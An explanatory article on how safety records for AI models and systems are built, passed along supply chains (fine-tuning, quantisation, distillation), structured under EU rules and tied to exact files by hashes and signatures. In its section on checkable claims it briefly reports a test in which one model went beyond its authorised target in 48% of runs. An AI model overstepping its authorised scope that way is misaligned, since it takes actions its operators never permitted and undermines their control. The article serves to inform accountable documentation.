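# Safety Records for AI Systems: What They Contain, Who Sees Them, and How They Survive the Supply Chain

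## What is an AI safety record, and who handles a model before it is used?

An AI safety record is the set of documents and data that identify an AI model or system and state what its makers tested, which risks they found, what they did about those risks, and when those statements stop applying. It is for people who have to make decisions about a system they did not build. A hospital's purchasing officer decides whether to buy the system, an engineer decides whether it needs another filter before launch, a regulator decides whether it may stay on the market, and a patient who got bad advice decides whether there are grounds for a complaint. None of them can decide by inspecting the system, because a language model is a file of several billion numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers how it will respond to a description of chest pain.

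The record usually has to cover the work of several organisations. One company trains a model, others alter it, host it and build software around it, and another puts the software to use. These organisations and components make up the AI supply chain, which EU texts call the "value chain". At each step, someone may change the system the record describes.

### Models and systems

A record can describe a model or a system, and people often confuse the two. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and 896 academic papers for definitions. They collected 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", and found the border between the two often unclear. For neural networks, they propose defining a model as an architecture (the layout of the network's calculations) and its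 trained parameters (the numbers set during training, also called weights), and a system as a model plus other components, including at least an interface for inputs and outputs. Under this definition, the instructions, filters, tools and databases around a model belong to the system. The *Glossary* of NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications and information policy, likewise defines a model as one component of a larger information system.

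The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, uses GPT-5 and ChatGPT to illustrate the difference between a model and a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) repeats the common comparison of a model to an engine, which goes nowhere without a chassis, wheels and steering.

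Two disputes that Sun and colleagues describe show why the border between model and system matters. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model's developer because system-level components had drawn out the behaviour. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data OpenAI had used to train the underlying model, and the service returned once OpenAI had added disclosures. The disclosures changed the system, but any personal data absorbed in training may well have remained in the model.

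### How a model changes on the way to its user

Developers first train a network on a very large body of text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The result is a base model. Anything others make from it by altering or combining parameters is a derivative model.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, usually specialised dataset. A developer might continue training a general model on a large collection of radiological images. This can change any of the model's parameters, including those with no obvious connection to the new subject.

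An adapter serves much the same purpose but leaves the original parameters unchanged. The fine-tuner trains a small set of extra parameters, which the software adds into the calculation. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a widely used type, the model uses W + BA in place of a weight matrix W, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or 1/256 as many. Because the adapter is a small file, people can share it separately, and a host can run one base model with a different adapter for each customer. A record for the base model then covers only part of what is running.

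Merging combines the parameters of two or more existing models, in the simplest case by averaging each parameter across the models. It needs no new training data. Each original model may have its own safety record, but none of those records contains a test of the merged model.

Quantisation means storing a model's parameters less precisely. Going from 16 bits to 4 reduces the number of values each parameter can take from 65,536 to 16. It also shrinks a model of 8 billion parameters from 16 gigabytes to roughly 4, which makes it cheaper to run. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the manual of the best-known public site for sharing models, recommends quantised versions to help users with limited computing power, and advises uploaders to document any differences in performance. Performance usually does differ, because rounding slightly changes most of the parameters.

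Distillation produces a new model, the "student", by training it on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". *Towards a Small Language Model Lifecycle Framework* (2025) distinguishes white-box distillation, in which the developer has access to the teacher's internal states, from black-box distillation, which needs only the teacher's answers. Black-box distillation complicates record-keeping because the teacher's developer need not take part or even know about it. It can also require little data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from state-of-the-art models.

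People who upload a derivative model to Hugging Face can name its base model in a metadata field. These entries are a simple form of lineage, the chain of models and datasets from which a model was made. Hugging Face's guide, *Model Cards*, lists four possible relations to the base model: fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantised version. Distillation is not on the list, so a student model could appear as a fine-tune of the smaller model it started from, with no record of its teacher.

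Other changes alter what the user gets but leave the parameter file identical. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every user's message. Tools let the model's output trigger actions such as a web search, a database query or an email. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a document store for passages relevant to the question and inserts them into the prompt. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that some parts of an AI system change much more often than others. A company may fine-tune a model once and update the document store continuously.

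Any of these changes can cause safety drift, an often unintended change in a model's safety behaviour. Measurement is needed to determine how large the effect is and whether the old test results still hold.

### An invented example: the triage assistant

In this fictional example, Company A trains a language model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens and releases it as an open-weight model, which means anyone can download the parameters. Company B fine-tunes it on 50 million tokens of medical text. Company C quantises B's version from 16 bits to 4, runs it on its own servers and sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. Company D uses C's API to build a patient-triage assistant, adding a system prompt, a document store of clinical guidelines, a tool that reads the appointment calendar and a filter on the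 answers. A hospital then deploys the assistant, which asks arriving patients about their symptoms and proposes how urgently each should see a doctor.

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) sorts the organisations in such a chain into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. A, B, D and the hospital fit those roles in that order, and a hospital with an AI diagnostic tool is one of Teichmann's examples of a deployer. Company C, the cloud host, fits less well. Schnurr treats a cloud host as an intermediary supplier, which may add its own tools to the models it carries. In EU law, a provider places a model or system on the market, a downstream provider builds a system on someone else's model, and a deployer uses the system in its work. Legal duties depend on the role, and one organisation can hold several. For example, a large technology company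 may train a model, build the product and use it in its own offices.

Each party in the triage chain has first-hand knowledge of its own work and depends on others for the rest.

| Party | Knows at first hand | Cannot know unless someone else discloses it |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | Its training data and methods; its own tests of the base model | What downloaders changed; that a hospital relies on a descendant of its model |
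| Company B | The medical text, the fine-tuning settings, its tests of the medical version | Training details that A did not publish; how its version behaves after C compresses it |
| Company C | The quantisation method, the servers, which file is running today | What A and B trained on; the clinical purpose behind D's requests |
| Company D | The system prompt, guidelines, tools and filter; its tests of the whole assistant | The training history; whether C has replaced the file behind the API |
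| The hospital | Its patients, how staff use the advice, the errors that staff notice | Almost everything inside the assistant |

This is normal in such chains if Neumann and Singh are right, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, that each actor can generally see and control only the components it manages. Contracts close some of the gaps. But in Schnurr's scenario for cloud services, the company that builds the final system has a contract with its host and may have none with the model's developer or the suppliers of fine-tuning data. Company D can ask C questions and write the answers into their contract, but it may have no relationship with A or B. The problem is worse when an AI agent chooses web services while it runs, because a search engine's operator may never learn that its results are used in a high-risk product.

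Open weights help with this problem but don't solve it. D could download A's model and B's version, test both and compare them with what C serves. Neumann and Singh accept that open weights give auditors much better access to a model's internals, but add that the software and infrastructure around an open model can stay opaque. The triage model's weights contain no readable list of the texts that A and B trained on, and no description of C's servers. Releasing the weights also means that A cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. If A finds a dangerous fault next year, it can publish a warning, but B, C and D may not read it.

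### From datasheets to system cards

The documents that now carry this information began as several proposals in 2018. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a standard way to document datasets. Machine learning had none, and developers were building products on datasets whose gaps they did not know about. The paper cites three commercial gender classifiers that were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong for up to 33% of darker-skinned women. Its model is the electronics industry, where even a simple capacitor comes with a datasheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A datasheet for a dataset answers questions about every stage from the motive for creating it to its maintenance. Gebru and colleagues wanted people to answer these questions by hand so that dataset creators would reflect on what they were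 doing. They noted that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains, and they did not intend it for version tracking.

A few months later, a group at IBM Research started from the opposite end of the chain. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) proposed a document for a whole AI service, modelled on the supplier's declaration of conformity used by telecommunications and transport firms, in which a supplier tests its own product and vouches for it in writing. The paper's example is a service that translates speech in one language into speech in another. It needs a speech recogniser, a translation model and a speech synthesiser, perhaps with a sentiment model as well, and the customer's developers see none of these separately. The paper also notes that safe components can form an unsafe system, and that it may be possible to build a safe system from unsafe components. Because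 a supplier free to choose its own metrics may choose flattering ones, the paper calls for standard metrics and test conditions.

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which was released in October 2018 and presented at a conference in 2019. They wanted buyers to know about a model's systematic errors before deployment, unlike with commercial face recognition, where the errors were discovered afterwards. Their model card was a record of one or two pages giving the model's version, its intended and out-of-scope uses, the data and metrics used to evaluate it, ethical considerations and caveats. Its most important job was to break the results down by group, for example by age, sex and skin type, and by combinations of these. They expected software developers to use the card to make design decisions, organisations to decide whether to adopt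 the model, and affected people to pursue a remedy. They accepted from the start that developers might be unable to provide details of the training data.

The model card became the common form. On Hugging Face it is now a text file in the model's folder, with a machine-readable header for details such as the licence, datasets and base model. But Mitchell and colleagues' two example cards were for detectors of smiling faces and toxic comments. Each detector does one narrow job, so a page or two can cover most of what a user needs to know about it.

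That stops being true once a product has many parts. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) describes BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot that combined several models with automated safety checks. One of its classifiers judged whether a user was adversarial. That classifier's performance depended on user feedback, evaluations by paid crowdworkers, and other safety classifiers that processed the crowdworkers' feedback. An accurate card for every classifier would have been little help to anyone trying to find out why the chatbot had failed.

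Neumann and Singh give a hypothetical case closer to the hospital example. An employee tells a company's mental health chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. A database supplies the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a third-party classifier labels the situation a crisis, and a language model writes a reply to match. A moment of stress ends up as a formal report. Every component may have worked as specified, and testing any one alone could have missed the problem. The triage assistant has the same structure. A's card might show excellent results on medical questions, but a patient could still get bad advice because the document store returned an outdated guideline.

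Meta's researchers proposed system cards to fill this gap. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Procope, Cheema and colleagues, describes a page with a diagram of a system's components, links to their model cards and a walkthrough that follows one input from start to finish. Meta's first system card, announced in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), covered the ranking of posts in the Instagram feed. Meta said it documented whole systems because the same kind of image classifier can be used to remove harmful posts or to recommend appealing ones, and a card for the classifier would not show which. Procope and colleagues acknowledged two problems that remain. Developers keep retraining and replacing component models, so someone must keep rewriting the card, and a detailed account of a system can help attackers.

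OpenAI used the name "system card" for a different kind of document. The system card attached to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is a long account of safety problems, tests by outside experts, changes to the model, and product-level measures such as monitoring and usage policies. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, for an image generator, cites both model cards and system cards as inspiration and also covers protections outside the model, including classifiers that check users' prompts. A document's title is a poor guide to its scope, because companies use these names differently. By 2025, according to Sidhpurwala and colleagues, Anthropic was also publishing system cards like OpenAI's, Meta had 22 of the explanatory kind, Microsoft put similar content into "Transparency Notes", and Google mostly kept to model cards.

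Even a thorough system card like OpenAI's covers only the system its publisher runs. A company that builds its own product on the same model can use the findings about the model, but it replaces much of the surrounding system with its own prompt, tools, documents and filters. In the triage example, only Company D can write the record for the whole assistant. For everything beneath the API, it has to rely on what Companies A, B and C have recorded and passed on.

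## What should the record contain?

Company D needs specific facts from the companies above it in the chain, and several groups have drawn up lists of what a record ought to contain. Two of the four most developed lists are in the EU's Code of Practice, a July 2025 code that providers may choose to follow to show they meet the AI Act. The Model Documentation Form describes any general-purpose model, and the Model Report is a longer safety report on the most capable ones. The third list, Annex IV of the AI Act, covers high-risk systems, meaning those used in areas the Act treats as sensitive, such as medicine. The fourth is a 2026 academic proposal for a "safety card" to accompany open-weight models. No single list would be enough for the triage assistant, but the four overlap a good deal.

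### What the model is

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, from a working group led by Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani, includes a Model Documentation Form as an appendix. The form starts with its own date and version number. The provider gives its legal name, the model's name and public versions, and the release dates worldwide and in the EU. The provider also gives evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a hash (a short code calculated from the model file) or the web address of the service. A "dependencies" field names any earlier general-purpose model that the provider modified to make this one.

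The next fields describe the model's properties. The Code recommends 20 words on the architecture and 100 on the design. The provider lists the kinds of input and output, their maximum sizes and the number of parameters. It also lists the distribution channels, the licence and any code or data released with the model. Under "use", it links to its acceptable use policy and describes the intended or prohibited uses, the kinds of system the model may or may not be built into, and the hardware and software the model needs.

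The remaining fields cover how the provider made the model, including the stages of training, what the training optimises for and the reasons for the main design choices. The provider ticks the data sources it used (web crawling, private datasets, user data, synthetic data and so on), gives the quantity of data, and explains how it selected and cleaned the data and checked it for illegal content, personal data and bias. It also reports the time, computation and energy (in megawatt-hours) used for training, and the computation needed to run a sample task.

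The recommended lengths add up to about 3,000 words. Company A would enter 8.0 × 10⁹ parameters and 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or about 7 × 10²³ for this model. EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which is about 14 times Company A's total.

However, the form has no field for safety test results. Company D could learn from it how much electricity the training consumed, but not how often the model misses a heart attack. A provider may also write "N/A" under intended uses if the model's licence is incompatible with specifying them. The form identifies a model and lists its ingredients, which D needs, but D would have to look elsewhere for evidence that the model is safe.

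### Where the model's behaviour came from

A model's safety behaviour can come partly from other models whose parameters it does not share. This can happen through distillation or through reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a second model scores the new model's answers during training. If the scoring model has a blind spot, the new model may acquire it. The Model Documentation Form covers this poorly. Its dependencies field is for modified and fine-tuned models, so a "teacher" model might appear only in the description of synthetic data, which the form reserves for regulators.

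Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, propose a safety card that puts this information ahead of benchmark scores. The card gives the model's identity and intended uses, then its "heritage". In the heritage part, the developer lists the base model, any merging, and every other model that influenced the training. For each of those other models, the developer states how it influenced the training and whether it affected the new model's skills, style or refusals. The next part lists the stages of safety training, whether people or AI systems supplied the feedback, and how much of the AI feedback people checked.

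The developer then describes how the model responded to harmful requests that were made directly, paraphrased, framed as role-play or escalated gradually over several messages. The next entries cover jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety training), medical advice, self-harm and child safety. The fifth part, benchmark scores, is optional. The last parts list known failures, untested areas and related documents. They also include a notice that the results apply only to this release and that anyone who modifies the model must update or replace the card.

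This order would help Company B. If B knew that A's refusals came from a feedback model that nobody had checked on medical questions, it would know what to test first. But lineage can only suggest where problems might be. Two companies can fine-tune the same base model on similar data and get different behaviour, and only a test will show the difference. The template partly accounts for this by strongly recommending the section on observed behaviour, with "Refuses 95% of direct requests" as a sample entry. So it still relies on measurement, and mainly gives standard benchmarks less prominence. Some of its tick boxes are also too vague to verify. A reader learns little from a tick beside "Resists role-play jailbreaks" unless the developer also fills in the test details, which the template requests only "if conducted".

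### Why the developer accepted the risks

The Code's Model Report comes closest to a reasoned case for safety. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 of the Code's safety chapter (available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) set out what the report contains. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the chapter. Company A would probably not be one of them, but A and D could still use the report's structure.

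Under Measure 7.1, the provider describes the model, its versions and its past and expected uses. The provider also specifies how it intends the model to behave, including which principles the model should follow, which instructions take priority, which topics it should refuse and what the system prompt says. This specification lets a reader tell a fault from a design decision. If the triage assistant declines to discuss drug doses, the hospital needs to know whether D intended that.

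Measure 7.2 covers the decision to go ahead. The provider explains in detail why the risks are acceptable, including its safety margins, and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It also explains how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. Company D's justification might depend on a nurse confirming every rating. It would then fail on any night the hospital ran the assistant without a nurse, and the hospital could see this in advance.

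Measure 7.3 covers the evidence. The provider reports how it identified and estimated risks, what it assumed about the model's use, and all test results relevant to the risks. For each test, it describes the tasks, the scoring, any comparison with human performance, and the elicitation, meaning testers' efforts to get the model's best performance. It compares the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when the model is fully elicited. It also describes the limitations of each safeguard, the provider's security measures, and the provider's development plans for the next six months.

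The provider must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These help a reader see how hard the questions were and whether the scoring was sensible, and random selection stops the provider from picking only flattering examples. Five samples are too few to estimate a failure rate. If one output in 20 is dangerous, five random samples will include a dangerous one only about 23% of the time. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission, can ask for more samples.

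Measure 7.4 adds any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers. A provider that used no outside evaluator must justify not using one. Measure 7.5 covers developments that could change the wider risk picture, such as a new training technique or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

### How the finished product works

A Model Report describes a model and mostly takes the product around it as given, while Annex IV starts with the product. The nine points in the European Commission's *Annex IV* begin with the system's intended purpose, provider and version, the hardware and other software it works with, its user interface and its instructions for use.

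The second point, which is the longest, covers how the provider developed the system, including any pre-trained systems it used from other companies and how it modified or integrated them. The provider explains how the software components feed into each other, what data it used, how people will oversee the system, what changes it has planned and how it protects the system from attack. It also records the trade-offs it made to meet the law's requirements. It includes test logs and test reports, and the people responsible sign and date the reports.

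Point three covers the system's capabilities and limits, including its accuracy for specific groups of people and the foreseeable ways it could cause harm. The provider then explains why its performance measures suit the system and describes its risk management and any later changes to the system. It lists the technical standards it applied, attaches its formal declaration that the system complies with EU law, and describes how it will monitor performance after release.

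Only Annex IV would require Company D to document the whole path from a patient's words to an urgency rating. That documentation would show an investigator looking into bad advice that the guideline store feeds the model and that the filter acts only on the answer. D would still depend on the other companies' records for everything beneath the API.

### A common core

Eight kinds of entry appear in some form in at least three of the four lists. Each one lets a reader make a decision they could not make without it.

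| Core field | What a reader could not decide without it |
|---|---|
| Identity and version | Whether the record describes the system in front of them |
| Lineage and components | Whether a fault reported in another company's model or software affects this product |
| Intended and excluded uses | Whether their own patients and purposes are covered |
| Training and data | Which languages, subjects or groups of people need extra testing |
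| Tests and results | Whether the system performs well enough, and better than the alternative |
| Known failures and safeguards | Which extra checks to add, and which existing ones they must not remove |
| Limits of validity | When to stop relying on the results |
| Reasons and responsibility | Whether they agree with the developer's judgement, and whom to challenge if not |

The list leaves out energy use because it would not help the hospital decide whether the assistant is safe, though it may matter for climate policy. The amount of computation is mainly useful for working out which legal duties apply.

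Sidhpurwala and colleagues call known failures perhaps the most actionable category for adopters, because a company that knows about a weakness can add a guardrail or have a person check the output. They also propose giving each known safety hazard an identifying number, as security researchers do for software vulnerabilities, so companies can tell when they are discussing the same flaw.

### What makes a statement checkable

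A record can have an entry in every field and still be useless. Chae and colleagues criticise safety sections that rely on disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content". That warning is true of practically every language model, so no test could contradict it, and it gives readers no reason to act differently.

Company D could instead write the following:

> Version 2.3, with its filter on, rated 12 of 400 urgent cases as non-urgent (3%; 95% confidence interval 1.7% to 5.2%). Three emergency doctors had judged the cases urgent. All the cases were in English and described adults. The result no longer applies if Company C replaces the model file.

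This entry gives the version, test, setting, result, uncertainty and limit of validity. The confidence interval is the range of true error rates that fit the result reasonably well. Someone else could run the same cases, and a different answer would show that something was wrong. Reporting accuracy by group, as Annex IV requires, would add useful detail. If five of the 12 missed cases were among 80 patients over 75, the error rate for that group would be about 6%, twice the overall figure. With so few cases, though, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%.

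*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) is the most detailed standard for such statements. It covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but much of it applies to any test. Its 28 criteria include the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of questions, the scoring method, the number of runs and a comparison with human performance. Developers should also say which scores would count as evidence for or against a dangerous capability, and whether they decided this before seeing the results.

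One of the standard's example answers shows why the last point matters. It describes an invented laboratory test that is easier than real laboratory work and on which human novices score 60%. A score below 60% would therefore be strong evidence that a model lacked expert-level troubleshooting skills, but a higher score would be only weak evidence that it had them. A reader given only a score of 55% or 65% would not know what it implied about the model's skills, or how strongly.

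The setting can change a result just as much. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared two scores for each of two OpenAI models on a virology test. When the models had to choose one correct answer, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. When they had to select every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Comparing a model with humans also changes how a result reads. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared it only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others.

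A more recent claim shows how missing details can make a result hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. OpenAI mentions the safeguards only for the older model, so it is unclear whether the two ran under the same conditions. The meaning of 0% also depends on the number of runs. With no failures in 30 runs, the true rate could still be about 10%, while with none in 3,000 it is probably below 0.1%. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added the useful caveat that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

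Checkable statements can still describe a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues say that their standard covers the quality of reporting, and that a report could meet it even if the evaluation was highly flawed. Such a report would still give readers enough information to notice the flaw.

### The developer's choices

Even a careful test result depends on decisions that no experiment can settle, such as what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers should disclose these as choices. Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life where they arise. Developers would add their decisions and reasons to the list, and regulators could compare companies without dictating the answers.

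One of Martino Lena's examples is how OpenAI scored refusals in dangerous-capability tests of GPT-6 Astra. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses 20. It scores 50% if refusals count as failures, 62.5% if the tester leaves them out and 70% if they count as successes. OpenAI counted them as successes. According to the system card, as quoted in the online commentary *GPT-6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, this gives "a conservative upper bound on performance". That is a sensible precaution against missing a dangerous skill, but it can also make a model that refuses more often look more capable. The commentary argues that the few large increases in Astra's scores were probably artefacts of this adjustment. Publishing the scores with and without it would let readers judge for themselves.

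Choosing when to stop testing can mislead in a similar way. Suppose an inadequate version of a product has a one-in-five chance of passing a test by luck. If a developer tests up to four such versions and stops when one passes, it has a 59% chance of a pass. A record that describes only the successful test would hide any earlier failures.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) made a related argument about assumptions in *Declare and Justify*. Developers often infer that a model cannot do something dangerous because it failed an easier substitute task. That inference holds only if any model capable of the dangerous task could also do the substitute, the testers got the model's best performance, and they considered all the relevant threats. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish and justify such assumptions, with outside experts reviewing them, and want development to stop if the justifications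 are inadequate. These assumptions are claims of fact, but how many missed emergencies are acceptable is a question of values, and a record has to show who answered it and how.

Existing forms already cover much of this. The Model Documentation Form includes the rationale for training choices, Annex IV includes trade-offs, and Measure 7.2 includes the decision to proceed. Under Measure 10.1 of the Code, providers also keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment, which the AI Office can see on request. Martino Lena acknowledges that the Code demands some justifications but objects that companies still decide which choices are worth explaining and in how much detail. This seems right. If a regulator set the list of questions, it could see when a company skipped an awkward one. A company could still give a bland answer, but the regulator would know which answer to follow up on.

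The argument is weaker for choices that have little to do with a particular product. Another of Martino Lena's examples is Anthropic's decision not to give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A product record would only need to state who tested the system independently, or why nobody did. The choices most worth recording are those that affected a reported result or the decision to release the product. In the triage case, these are what counted as an error, what error rate was acceptable, when D set that limit, how many versions it tested, why it stopped testing and who approved the release.

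### How long should the record be?

Every extra field takes time to fill in and to read. The Spanish AI supervisor's guide to Annex IV-style documentation, AESIA's *Technical documentation guideline*, is itself more than 50 pages long. Chae and colleagues acknowledge evidence from other fields that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform people. Such disclosures can also crowd out more useful information and weaken competition. The researchers reply that model cards are for technically skilled readers. That reply holds for Companies B and D, but less well for the hospital's purchasing officer and hardly at all for a patient.

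Longer forms also do not guarantee better evidence. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns that completing a checklist cannot show that a system's measurements support the claims made about it. A company might use a long form to make weak testing look thorough.

But much of the useful information takes little work to provide. McCaslin and colleagues wrote their own sample answers and found that many of their criteria could be answered in a few sentences. A developer that has run a proper test already knows the version, the number of cases and the stopping point. Some rules also reduce the burden. The amended AI Act lets small and mid-sized firms give the Annex IV information on a simplified form, according to the European Commission's *Article 11*, and the Code lets them put less detail in a Model Report. Under the Code's transparency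 chapter, a company that becomes the provider of a general-purpose model by modifying it has to document only the modification. Company B would describe its 50 million tokens of medical text and leave Company A to describe the other 15 trillion, so a reader would need both records.

The best compromise is probably a one-page summary of the core fields, with links to test reports and technical documents. A purchasing officer can read the page, and an engineer or regulator can follow the links.

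### A specimen record for the triage assistant

Company D would assemble this record but could not fill in every field itself. The provider can supply evidence about the assistant's capabilities and limits, but the hospital, as the deployer, has to show that this evidence applies to its own patients. All the entries are invented.

| Field | Entry | Who can fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Version 4, 20 November 2026. Approved by D's head of clinical safety | D |
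| System | Triage assistant 2.3: system prompt 14, guidelines of 1 November 2026, calendar tool (read-only), answer filter 3.1 | D |
| Model in use | B's medical model, stored at 4 bits. File hash matches the tested file | C |
| Lineage | A's base model (8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens); fine-tuned by B (50 million tokens); quantised by C from 16 bits to 4 | A, B and C, each for its own step |
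| Safety training | A trained the model to refuse harmful requests, using human feedback. B added none and did not retest refusals | A and B |
| Influence of other models | A: none. B: unknown for 8 million tokens of purchased text | A and B |
| Intended use | Suggesting urgency for adults who arrive at the hospital and write in English. A nurse confirms every rating | D |
| Excluded use | Children, pregnancy, telephone triage, use without a nurse | D |
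| Main test | 12 of 400 urgent cases rated non-urgent (3%; 95% interval 1.7% to 5.2%). Filter on, no nurse involved. Over-75s: 5 of 80. Five random cases and the full report attached | D |
| Known failures | Underrates chest pain when the patient calls it indigestion | D |
| Safeguards | Filter blocks drug doses. Nurse reviews every rating | D for the filter; hospital for the nurse |
| Choices | D set a 5% limit on missed urgent cases before testing, and applied it to the observed rate, not the top of the interval. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 failed at 7% and 6%. Testing stopped when 2.3 passed | D |
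| Weakness of the evidence | D used the same 400 cases for all three versions, so the result may flatter 2.3 | D |
| Independent testing | None. D had no budget for it before launch | D |
| Local check | No misses in 60 past urgent cases from this hospital. A true rate of up to about 5% remains possible | Hospital |
| Results stop applying if | C changes the model file; D changes the prompt, guidelines, tool or filter; the hospital removes the nurse's review or admits an excluded group | C, D and hospital, each for its own changes |

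## How can a reader tell which model a record describes?

The specimen record describes triage assistant 2.3, running a particular 4-bit copy of Company B's medical model. The hospital could read the whole record and still be using a different model. B may have uploaded a corrected model under the same name last week, C may have compressed an older download, or an intruder may have altered the file on C's server. The hospital could not detect any of these from the name "B's medical model", which would still be accurate in the first two cases and plausible in the third.

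Names are weak evidence on public model sites too. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, points out that nothing on sites such as Hugging Face or Kaggle shows that an uploaded model matches what its trainers intended. A reader needs a way to identify the file itself and then find out who vouches for it.

### How a hash identifies a file

A program calculates a cryptographic hash from a file's entire contents. In SHA-256, a common method, the program pads the file, divides it into 512-bit blocks, and mixes each block in turn into a 256-bit running value. The final value is the hash. It is usually written as 64 characters, whether the file is a 16-gigabyte model or one line of text.

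The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single bit of the file typically changes about half the bits of the hash. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as a given file. If D's record includes the hash of the tested file, anyone with a file can calculate its hash and check whether it is the tested file.

A model usually consists of several files, including the parameters, the settings and the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens. Replacing the tokeniser can change the model's answers even if the parameters stay the same. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, therefore recommends a manifest that lists every file with its hash. A program can also calculate one "root" hash from the manifest, so that other documents can refer to the whole model by a single code.

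A reader cannot tell from a hash who published it. An intruder who replaces a model on a download page can also replace the hash listed beside it.

### What a signature adds

A digital signature prevents that substitution, provided the reader knows which key belongs to the author. The author holds two linked keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anyone may have. For B's medical model, signing and checking would go as follows:

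1. B calculates a hash for every file and lists them in a manifest.
2. B's software calculates a signature from the manifest and B's private key.
3. B publishes the files, the manifest and the signature.
4. C downloads them and checks the signature with B's public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the manifest.
5. C calculates the hashes of the files on its own disk and compares them with the manifest. Every file it uses must match.

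B can put its safety record in the signed statement as well, which ties the record both to B and to those exact files.

C still needs to know that the public key belongs to B, which a certificate from a trusted third party can confirm. But anyone who steals B's long-lived private key can sign malicious files in B's name, so Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends its own open-source signing service as the default. Sigstore issues short-lived certificates tied to an identity, such as an email address, and records each signing in a public log.

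CoSAI distinguishes claims about integrity (this model has this hash), provenance (this process made it from these inputs) and properties (it got this score on this test). A signature on any of these claims shows who made it and that nobody has edited it since, but not that it is true. If D signs a statement that the assistant missed 12 of 400 urgent cases, D may still have miscounted. CoSAI says customers should stop trusting anyone who signs false claims, but this helps only after somebody discovers the falsehood.

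CoSAI also accepts that signing a model does not guarantee its performance, fairness or robustness. Its suggestion that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence is less convincing, because if B released a dangerous model, B's signature would be good evidence that the danger came from B.

If an insider alters a model after training but before publication, a signature made at publication will cover the altered version. CoSAI recommends signing the files as soon as they exist and checking the signature as close as possible to the moment of use.

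### Who signs models now

The main tool for this is the OpenSSF Model Signing specification. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to verify that models are authentic and untampered. It uses one signature to cover the whole list of hashes and works with Sigstore, conventional certificates or plain key pairs.

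Some large publishers now sign their models. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM announced that it had signed every version of its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* gives commands for checking models up to and beyond Granite 5.0, but still calls signing "an experimental feature" that may change in incompatible ways. OpenSSF and Google have also built a prototype for Kaggle that signs models automatically when people upload them. This requires no extra work from the uploader, but the signature cannot reveal changes made before the upload.

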